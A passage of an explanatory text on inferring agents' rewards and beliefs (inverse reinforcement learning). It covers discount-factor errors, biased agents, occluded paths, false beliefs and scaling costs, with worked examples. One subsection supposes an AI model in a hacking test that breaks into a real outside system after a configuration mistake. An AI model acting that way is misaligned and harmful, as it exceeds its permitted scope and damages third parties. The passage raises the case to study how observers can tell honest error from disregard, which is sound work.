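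Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in γ, so when their condition holds, a small enough error in γ has little effect. Both this bound and Skalse and Abate's seemingly contradictory result on discount factors are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one set of reward parameters, which rules out shaping, and in their experiments the observer had only one number to infer. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function. An observer who already knows most of an agent's rewards is therefore much less vulnerable to an error in γ than one who has to infer them all.

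The proportional limit can be far too loose to be useful in practice. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it allows a KL divergence of up to 80.

### When irrational agents reveal more

A biased agent's goals are not necessarily harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated agents with eight kinds of bias or noise, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error. They measured an observer's log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer who learns nothing keeps the log loss of the prior.

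The researchers first tested the agents in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. When the observer knew the agent's exact bias and saw 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of bias revealed more about the reward function, at some strength, than perfectly rational choices did. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. Optimism helped most. The researchers picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, so this shows that biases can help, not that they usually do.

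A driving simulation shows why short-sighted planning can make a driver's preferences easier to infer. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars, and an observer has to infer how much the driver cares about speed. Drivers who plan well ahead merge in much the same way however much they care about speed. Short-sighted drivers swerve off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed and merge if they care less, so the observer can tell the two preferences apart.

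The table gives results for drivers with three planning horizons. The first result is the typical probability assigned to the true reward function among four candidates, calculated from the log loss. The other two, similarity and reward, come from a separate method that returns a single reward function. Similarity is 1 if the inferred weights have the right proportions. Reward is 1 for the best possible driving and 0 for driving straight on at constant speed.

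| Steps planned ahead | Probability of the true reward function | Similarity of the weights | Reward from planning with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.86 |

With the longest horizon, the observer did no better than guessing among the four functions. But planning with the badly wrong weights still scored 0.86, and the most accurate weights didn't produce the best driving. A reward function's accuracy is therefore different from its usefulness for planning, although the second method had the unrealistic advantage of starting its search from the true weights.

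All this assumes that the observer has the right model. When the observer assumed the softmax rule with β = 10 for agents with other biases, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may take a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find a larger one. The softmax observer concludes that the two rewards are almost equally valuable.

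An observer can score worse than the prior and still usually pick the right goal. With two equally likely goals, the prior has a log loss of 0.69. An observer that gives the true goal a probability of 0.9 in four cases out of five and 0.01 in the fifth has an average log loss of 1.01. It ranks the true goal first 80% of the time but scores worse than the prior because it is so confident when it is wrong. Log loss combines errors in ranking with errors in confidence, so *Human irrationality* can't show how much of the added loss came from each.

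A roughly correct model of the agent's bias often avoided most of the error in the inferred goal. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed the softmax rule. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, gave better results than treating the behaviour as random error.

The agents were all simulated because nobody can be sure what real people want, which makes inferences about their goals hard to test. Labelling examples raises the same problem. In Lunar Lander, the researchers avoided it by giving the players a goal.

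### When a simple wrong model is good enough

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the softmax rule is too simple for machines that learn from people. They want models that vary with the person, the context and time. A doctor may judge a machine's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does, and anyone's judgement can change as they get tired or learn more. Their position paper reports no experiments, and they accept that more realistic models would probably make learning harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges such criticism but notes that the rule has been useful in practice.

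Skalse and Abate's results help show when the criticism matters. If tiredness or context only makes people more or less reliable, β varies but the best action is still the most frequent one, so a softmax observer can still find the best policies, though it may rank the others wrongly. If context changes which action people choose most often without changing what they want, the observer may get even the best policies wrong, as with the walker who takes the stairs every morning because he thinks the lane is flooded.

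A simple model is good enough for choosing a plan if people usually choose correctly and the plan is for the same setting in which the observer watched them. Route planning on familiar roads comes close to meeting these conditions, which may be why the choice of softmax method made so little difference in Google Maps. A simple model is also good enough for ranking a short list of goals if the costs are known and people's errors are brief and unrelated to one another. But a wrong β distorts the observer's probabilities even when the ranking is right. If a system acts only when it assigns a goal 95% probability, its developers should first check, on cases with known goals, that the goals it assigns that probability are correct about 95% of the time.

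The simple model is most dangerous when a machine will optimise the inferred rewards in a new setting. Good predictions are weak evidence that those rewards are safe to optimise, because the softmax rule can fit almost any behaviour and small errors can have serious consequences, as Schwarzer and colleagues' robot arm showed. A practical precaution is to infer the rewards under several plausible models and compare the resulting plans. For example, a navigation app doesn't need to determine whether the walker dislikes stairs, misjudges distances or chooses carelessly if it would send him down the lane in every case. But if one of those models would lead it to send him up the stairs, the app should ask him before it chooses a route.

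## Why unobserved states make inference hard in large spaces

In most of the examples so far, the observer saw every step the agent took, but real observers miss a great deal. A wall may hide part of the walker's route, nobody can see what he believes about the lane, and he has never been to some parts of town.

If a wall hides part of an agent's route, the observer can usually work out what probably happened behind it, although the calculation can become enormous. If the agent's beliefs are hidden, the observer can mistake a false belief for a different goal. If the agent never enters a state, its behaviour provides little or no evidence of what it would do there, and more computing power can't supply the missing evidence.

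### Filling the gaps in a hidden path

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes a robot that has to slip past other robots on patrol. It can see only part of their route from its lookout, and it infers their reward function to predict where they will go next.

Maximum-entropy methods search for reward weights that reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations. If the robot ignores the time steps it doesn't observe, those totals will leave out whatever happens behind the wall. For example, if all the stairs are behind the wall, the robot will infer that people never climb stairs.

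The usual remedy is expectation–maximisation, a general method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. The observer needs the hidden steps to infer the rewards, and it needs the rewards to work out the hidden steps, so it alternates between them:

1. Guess the reward weights at random and calculate the softmax policy that they imply.
2. In the expectation step, consider every way the agent could have got from where it disappeared to where it reappeared. Weight each one by its probability under the current policy, given the visible steps, and average the feature totals.
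3. In the maximisation step, treat those averages as if they were real observations, and find the reward weights that reproduce them.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when they no longer change.

Suppose the walker goes to A on 100 mornings. On 40 of them, the observer sees him take the stairs 10 times and the lane 30 times. Fog hides his route on the other 60, but the observer sees his boots when he arrives, and they are muddy 40 times and clean 20 times. The observer knows that β = 1 and that the walker's boots get muddy on 90% of trips by the lane and 20% of trips by the stairs. It wants to infer how much better the lane is for him.

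If the observer starts by guessing that the two routes are equally good, the probability that the walker took the stairs is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) = 0.18 after a muddy arrival and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89 after a clean one. The expected number of trips by the stairs is therefore 10 + 40 × 0.18 + 20 × 0.89, or about 35. A softmax walker who takes the stairs that often must value the lane log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 more than the stairs, and the observer uses this figure in the next round.

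| Round | Lane's advantage before | Expected trips by the stairs | Lane's advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 35.1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 30.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 29.1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 28.7 | 0.91 |

The estimate settles at 0.92. This is lower than the 1.10 that the 40 visible mornings alone would have given, because the walker seems to have used the stairs a little more often in the fog.

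This example has only one stopping point, but larger problems can have several, and some of them are poor solutions. Arora and colleagues therefore repeat the process from different random starts and keep the result with the highest entropy. They also developed a faster version for a robot that keeps receiving new observations. It stores the average feature totals from earlier sessions and combines them with the new ones, weighting each by its number of paths. In simulation, this version learned about as well as starting again with all the data, and the robot ran out of time less often. However, it never uses its improved estimate of the rewards to refill old gaps.

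Sometimes the observer gets a noisy signal instead of a gap. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, let the watching robot listen to a patrolling robot it mostly can't see. The sound fades with the square of the distance, so its loudness suggests where the patroller is, and a change in loudness suggests which way it is going. The observer could pick the most likely position for each sound separately, but the patroller might have had no way of getting from one to the next in time. Their method weighs whole paths instead:

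P(path | sounds) ∝ P(path) × Π P(sound at step t | state and action at step t)

where Π means multiplying over all the steps. P(path) depends on how the world works and on the current estimate of the patroller's policy.

Part of an action can also be hidden. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot that works beside a person picking fruit. The person grips ripe and unripe fruit with different force, but the robot can't see this force. Expectation–maximisation works here too, treating the force as the missing data.

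### From 10^20 histories to 2,000 operations

If the agent could be in any of 10 states at each of 20 unobserved steps, there are 10^20 possible histories. A computer checking a billion of them per second would take about 3,000 years. Shahryari and Doshi call summing over every history infeasible in realistic problems and estimate the sum by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one part of the path while holding the rest fixed.

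In many cases the observer can get the exact answer without listing the histories. Feature totals are sums over steps, so it needs only the probability of each state and action at each step. The forward–backward method calculates the state probabilities in two passes. The forward pass uses what the observer saw before a given step, and the backward pass uses what it saw afterwards:

F(t + 1, s′) = P(o | s′) × Σ F(t, s) × P(s′ | s)

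B(t, s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × P(o | s′) × B(t + 1, s′)

Here o is what the observer sees at step t + 1, and P(s′ | s) averages over the agent's actions. The probability that the agent was in state s at step t is proportional to F(t, s) × B(t, s). Seeing nothing also counts as an observation. If the observer has a clear view of the square and does not see the agent, P(o | s′) is 0 for every state in the square.

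Each step combines 10 earlier states with 10 later ones, so a pass over 20 steps takes about 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 operations. This works because the current state contains everything that affects what happens next, so histories that reach the same state can share the rest of the calculation.

Inference becomes slow again when the state itself is complicated. Suppose the agent is moving through a building with 20 hidden yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is locked. These give 2^20 = 1,048,576 states and about 10^12 pairs of earlier and later states. A computer that processes a billion pairs per second would take about 18 minutes for one step and about six hours for 20 steps.

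The observer also has to solve the planning problem again in every round, because new reward weights imply a new policy. Rawat and Rust note that the number of operations in each repetition of the Bellman equation is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions in this building, each repetition takes over 4 trillion operations. When γ = 0.99, the computer needs nearly 700 repetitions to cut the error by a factor of a thousand. Policy iteration, an alternative, needs far fewer repetitions, but the work in each grows with the cube of the number of states, which is about 10^18 here.

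Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, consider expectation–maximisation slow and prone to settling on poor solutions. Their method sums the probabilities of the possible hidden steps and directly adjusts the reward weights to find the most probable ones given the visible steps and a prior. To keep the sum short, it searches forwards from the last visible step before a gap and backwards from the first one after it, and includes only the hidden steps it finds.

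Direct adjustment was much faster and more accurate than expectation–maximisation on a small grid where a drone tracks a fugitive, and it helped a robot arm learn to sort onions by watching a person. However, both methods look for rewards that make the visible steps probable, so direct adjustment can also get stuck. The observer must also know which steps it missed and how noisy its sensors are. This requirement is reasonable for a camera whose view is partly blocked by a pillar, but less so for a person watching a stranger.

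### Hidden influences that last

The econometric derivation of the softmax rule already includes hidden variables, the preference shocks that only the agent knows about. Rust assumed that these shocks were independent from one step to the next, so the observer can average them out of each choice separately and doesn't have to consider the rapidly growing number of possible shock histories. The probability of a long series of choices is then the product of the softmax probabilities for each choice.

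Suppose instead that the walker's sore knee lasts all week. His knee is sore in half of all weeks, and in those weeks he takes the lane on 95% of mornings. In the other weeks he takes the stairs on 95% of mornings. Over a year he uses each route half the time, so an observer who assumes independent shocks concludes that he doesn't care which he takes. The observer expects him to take the stairs every morning in about 3% of five-day weeks, but he does so in 39%.

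The observer might notice this pattern and try to fix the model by adding yesterday's route to the state. Within any given week, the walker repeats yesterday's route about 90% of the time, which looks like a strong dislike of changing routes. Then the council closes the stairs for one morning in a week when his knee is fine. The observer predicts a 10% chance that he will return to the stairs the next day, but the real chance is 95%. A council that trusted this model might think a one-day closure was enough to change people's habits.

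To get this right, the observer has to include the knee's soreness in the state, infer how the knee felt each morning, and solve a planning problem in which the walker expects the soreness to last. If each of four actions has its own lasting shock with 10 possible levels, every visible state becomes 10,000 states. Rawat and Rust mention methods that average over lasting shocks one step at a time, but describe them as still burdensome. Bayesian sampling methods can avoid the independence assumption by drawing values for the shocks along with the unknown rewards.

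Permanent differences are easier to handle. If some people always like stairs and others never do, the observer only has to average over the two types once per person.

### How a false belief can look like a different goal

The agent may also be missing information. A partially observable Markov decision process describes an agent that receives only clues about the state. Its belief, b, gives a probability for each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

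b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The agent then chooses the action that seems best given its goal and its belief. An observer who sees the actions but not the beliefs can try to infer both together:

P(g, b₀, b₁, … | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × Π P(a_t | b_t, g) × P(b_t | b_{t−1}, s_t)

where g is the goal, b₀ is the agent's starting belief and a_t is its action at step t. To find the probability of a goal alone, the observer adds up the results over all the possible beliefs.

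Ramírez and Geffner extended goal recognition to agents of this kind in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011). For each possible goal, their observer simulates the agent many times and uses the share of runs that match the observed actions as the likelihood of that goal. The observer is given the agent's initial beliefs but not what the agent later observes.

*Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also treats the starting belief as unknown. In one of its examples, a student walks past a Korean food truck to look at a parking space round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People tend to infer that he was hoping for a Mexican truck. An observer who considered only his final choice would conclude that he liked Korean food best.

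A smaller example shows how an observer can confuse beliefs with goals. A woman wants either tea or coffee. The coffee is in the left cupboard and the tea is in the right one, but there is a 20% chance that she believes the reverse. 90% of the time, she opens the cupboard where she thinks her drink is. The observer initially thinks she is equally likely to want either drink, then sees her open the left cupboard, look inside, and move to the right one.

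| What she wants and believes | Before she acts | After she opens the left cupboard | After she moves to the right cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, with the right belief | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Coffee, with the wrong belief | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tea, with the right belief | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Tea, with the wrong belief | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

After she opens the left cupboard, the observer gives coffee a probability of 0.74. An observer who assumed she knew where everything was would give it 0.90. If she were equally likely to be right or wrong about which cupboard holds what, her choice would reveal nothing about what she wants, because someone who wants tea and has the cupboards mixed up opens the same one as someone who wants coffee and knows where it is.

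Her second action is more informative because by then she has seen the coffee. Both kinds of tea drinker now know where to go, and the probability that she wants tea rises to 0.76. An agent's actions after it learns the truth are therefore especially good evidence of its goal. The walker who thinks the lane is flooded never provides this evidence, because he never checks the lane.

Inaction raises the same problem. As *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* points out, a friend who stays home may know a good restaurant but not be hungry, or be hungry but not know where to go. An observer who wants to follow a friend to a good meal has to find a friend who is hungry and knows a good restaurant.

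### How well joint inference scales

A belief is harder to infer than a state because it assigns a probability to every state, and there are infinitely many ways to do that. Suppose the observer allows only three attitudes to each of the building's 20 features: the agent thinks it is true, thinks it is false or has no idea. That still leaves 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible beliefs.

Studies of human inference mostly keep the list of beliefs short. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* uses a treasure-hunt game in which coloured barriers block some chests. To pass a barrier, a player needs an amulet that only one wizard of the barrier's colour has. On each turn, the player can explore or pay to watch another character who knows where the amulet is. The player doesn't know which chest that character wants, so each step the character takes is evidence about both which chest it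 wants and where the amulet is.

On one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps before acting. When the researchers added two more wizards, the average rose to 7.0, as the model predicted. Across 54 versions of the game, the number of steps people watched had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's predictions.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports four more experiments, with up to two characters to watch and correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. The correlations show that people are good at judging when watching is worthwhile, but don't measure how accurately anyone inferred a goal or belief. Although the game board is only 12 squares by 11, Ying and colleagues used particles, as Sequential Inverse Plan Search does, and calculated all the probabilities in advance. In three of the four experiments, the characters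 always knew where the amulet was, so false beliefs couldn't arise.

In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) infer rewards in partially observable problems with tens of thousands of states, where earlier methods could handle only tens. When an agent can't observe the full state, its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far, so an optimal policy can need unlimited memory. They limit the policy to a fixed amount of memory and improve it through a series of linear approximations, which guarantees only that no small change would make it better. They also give the learner a description of the task, such as reaching a target and returning home without leaving the road.

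The gain in size is large, but the observer in this work has an easier job than one watching the woman in the kitchen. Djeumou and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the demonstrator's beliefs, or can calculate them from what the demonstrator saw and did.

A person in a household scene could hold far more possible beliefs than a player in the treasure-hunt game. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) infers what a person is looking for and where they think it is from videos with about 36 actions each. It keeps a separate set of probabilities for each object's location. With 10 objects and 8 possible places, that takes 80 numbers, whereas a joint belief would cover more than a billion arrangements. This assumes that beliefs about different objects are independent, which would be wrong for someone who knows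 that the cups are next to the plates but doesn't know where either is.

A language model replaces the planner. It estimates how probable each action would be for a person with a given goal and belief, and the observer combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. Training a very large model for this would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues train a small one and use it to adjust the large one:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

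Their best system answered 81.3% of questions about goals and beliefs correctly, 4.6 points more than the previous best method. People scored 93.0%. Without special training, accuracy rose only from 65.2% with 8 billion parameters to 69.4% with 405 billion. A trained model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the untrained model with 405 billion. These language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of the training than for what current models can do.

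### An AI model that is told it is in a simulation

Beliefs and goals can be just as hard to separate when the agent is an AI system. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that the computers around it are simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model then breaks into a real outside system.

A model that believed it was in a simulation, and so thought it was just doing the exercise, might have taken the same actions as one that realised the systems were real but cared only about finishing the task. We can't tell from the actions alone which explanation is right.

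Checking whether the model tried to hide its actions would help only a little. If it didn't try, that would be some evidence that it didn't know it was doing wrong, but a model that expected no objections would have had nothing to hide. The model could also have seen signs that the systems were real but discounted them, which would fall between the two explanations.

If an agent gives too little weight to evidence that would stop it from completing its task, its beliefs depend partly on its goals. The formula for joint inference doesn't describe such an agent well, because it assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the task in a properly sealed environment, with increasingly strong signs that the systems are real. A model that had made an honest mistake should stop when the signs become clear.

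### States the agent never visits

A thousand recorded paths of 100 steps each contain 100,000 state visits. Even if every visit were to a different state, they would cover only 9.5% of the 1,048,576 states in the building. Real paths overlap, so the true share is usually much smaller.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) show in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that if a softmax agent's reward for one action in each state is known, its behaviour identifies its values and rewards in every state it has some chance of reaching. They call the problem ill-posed outside those states. The formula for recovering rewards in a state needs the probability of each action there, and an agent that never reaches the state leaves no record from which to estimate those probabilities.

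A softmax agent will eventually try everything it can reach, so unlimited data would fill many of these gaps, but this could take far too long. If reaching a state takes 20 wrong turns in a row, and the agent makes each one with probability 0.119, it will get there about once in 3 × 10^18 attempts.

Avoidance is some evidence of what an agent values. Suppose the agent passes a side door 1,000 times and never opens it. The observer can be 95% confident that the agent would open it less than 0.3% of the time. If β = 1 and the only alternative is to walk on, the softmax rule implies that going through the door is worth at least 5.8 less. But the difference could also be 6 million, since the door might lead to a slightly longer corridor or a fatal drop. The observer also can't tell whether the agent dislikes opening the door or what is behind it.

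### What observers assume about unvisited states

A program that returns a complete reward function must assign a reward to every state, including those with no data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that one implementation of the maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods gives every unvisited state the lowest possible reward, so a robot that follows the inferred rewards always tries to return to places the demonstrator went. This may be a sensible precaution near a cliff, but it has no support as a claim about what the demonstrator wanted. A newly opened short cut would get the same reward as the cliff.

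A common alternative is to assume that the reward depends on features that visited and unvisited states share. If each of the building's 20 features adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the observer has to infer 20 weights instead of a million separate rewards. A few dozen well-chosen states could be enough to infer them all. Using fixed amounts assumes that the features don't interact. A walker may slightly dislike mud and darkness, but refuse to go near a muddy lane in the dark. Allowing every pair of features to interact adds another 190 weights, and the observer can't estimate the weight for mud in the dark if the walker has never encountered both at once.

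Neural networks can learn interactions without a list of them. Kang and colleagues train one network to estimate Q, the value of each action, by minimising the average of

−log π(a | s) + (only for the action with a known reward) × (r(s, a) + γ × average V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The logarithmic term trains the network to predict the agent's actions, and the squared term makes the values consistent with the soft Bellman equation. Copying an agent is easier than inferring its rewards because it needs only the logarithmic term.

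The squared term is hard to calculate from real data because the observer sees only one next state at a time. Suppose an action costs nothing, γ = 1, and the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The action's correct value is 5, but each observation is off by 5, so the squared error is 25 even when the network has the right value. A network trained on that error might distort the values of the two states to bring them closer together. Kang and colleagues avoid this with a second network that learns the average value of the next state, so that the program can subtract the part of the error due to chance.

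Their method doesn't have to estimate the probability of every transition. They regard a method as scalable only if it can handle at least 20^10 states, or about 10 trillion. In simulations based on Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, their method matched or outperformed existing ones. They prove that the error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the conditions for such results. For example, the networks must be able to represent the correct values, and a small training loss must imply a small error in those values.

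But this guarantee averages the error over the states the agent visits. The network also produces outputs for other states, and these depend on its design and training as well as the data. Two networks could have the same outputs along every recorded path and completely different outputs for the room behind the side door. Comparing several networks trained from different starting points can reveal some of these differences, although networks with the same design may all have the same error.

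Extrapolation works best when the reward has a simple form that carries over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs after training. A policy trained to match the demonstrator's behaviour failed completely. An ant retrained with a reward function inferred by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning found a new way to crawl, although no demonstration had shown an ant with two working legs. The proof behind that method assumes that the result of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on the state, which Rawat and Rust say is rarely true in economics.

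### How hard the planning problem is, and when it gets easier

When an agent's path or beliefs are hidden, much of the difficulty comes from having to solve its planning problem repeatedly. The number of states in that problem grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state, which Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. If an observer divides each of d continuous quantities, such as position, speed or fuel, into N levels, there are N^d states. With 10 levels, six quantities give a million states and twelve give a trillion.

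Nobody can avoid this in general by finding a better algorithm. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) that covers problems with d_s continuous state variables and d_c continuous action variables. For a fixed discount factor, the work needed in the worst case to calculate the value function to within an error ε grows at least as fast as

(1 / ε)^(2 × d_s + d_c)

Halving the error takes about four times as much work with one state variable and a short list of actions, but about two million times as much with ten state variables and one continuous action.

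Hidden information makes planning harder still. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that for partially observable problems without a time limit or discounting, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy achieves a given reward. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy, but it may take impractically long.

These results are for the worst case, and many problems have a structure that makes them much easier. If only one feature of the building can change at a time, each state leads to at most 21 states, including itself, so the program has to consider about 22 million pairs of states instead of 10^12. Each stretch of road on a map also connects to only a few others, which helped make it practical to infer rewards on a map with 200 million states for Google Maps.

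Having few actions to choose from can also help. Rust argued in 1997 that random sampling could then break the curse of dimensionality, but researchers still debate how widely the result applies. Neural networks can represent some smooth value functions with relatively few parameters, although finding them may be very hard. Rawat and Rust say there is no formal proof that either technique breaks the curse, but they are encouraged by the success of programs that play chess and Go.

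Some problems contain an action that resets everything, and this can remove the need for planning altogether. When a bus company replaces an engine, the old engine's mileage no longer matters. The future after a replacement is the same whatever state the bus was in, so it cancels when the observer compares two states. If replacing the engine costs the same in both and β = 1, then

V(s₁) − V(s₂) = log π(replace | s₂) − log π(replace | s₁)

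Suppose the company replaces the engine in 1% of months when the mileage is low and in 10% of months when it is high. A low-mileage bus is then worth log(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.3 more than a high-mileage one. The observer can calculate this difference from the replacement rates alone, without solving the Bellman equation. But the observer still needs records of both kinds of bus, so this doesn't help with states that never appear in the data.

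If the building's 20 features changed independently and each observation concerned only one of them, the observer could track each feature separately, using about 80 operations per step instead of 10^12. But an agent that can see the features will usually take several into account at once, and then observing its actions makes the observer's beliefs about those features depend on each other. Suppose the walker takes the stairs whenever the lane is muddy or dark, and each is true on half of all mornings, independently of the other. When he takes the stairs, the probabilities of mud and darkness both rise to 0.67. An observer who kept only those two probabilities and treated them as independent would assign an 11% chance to the lane being dry and light, which the walker's choice has ruled out.
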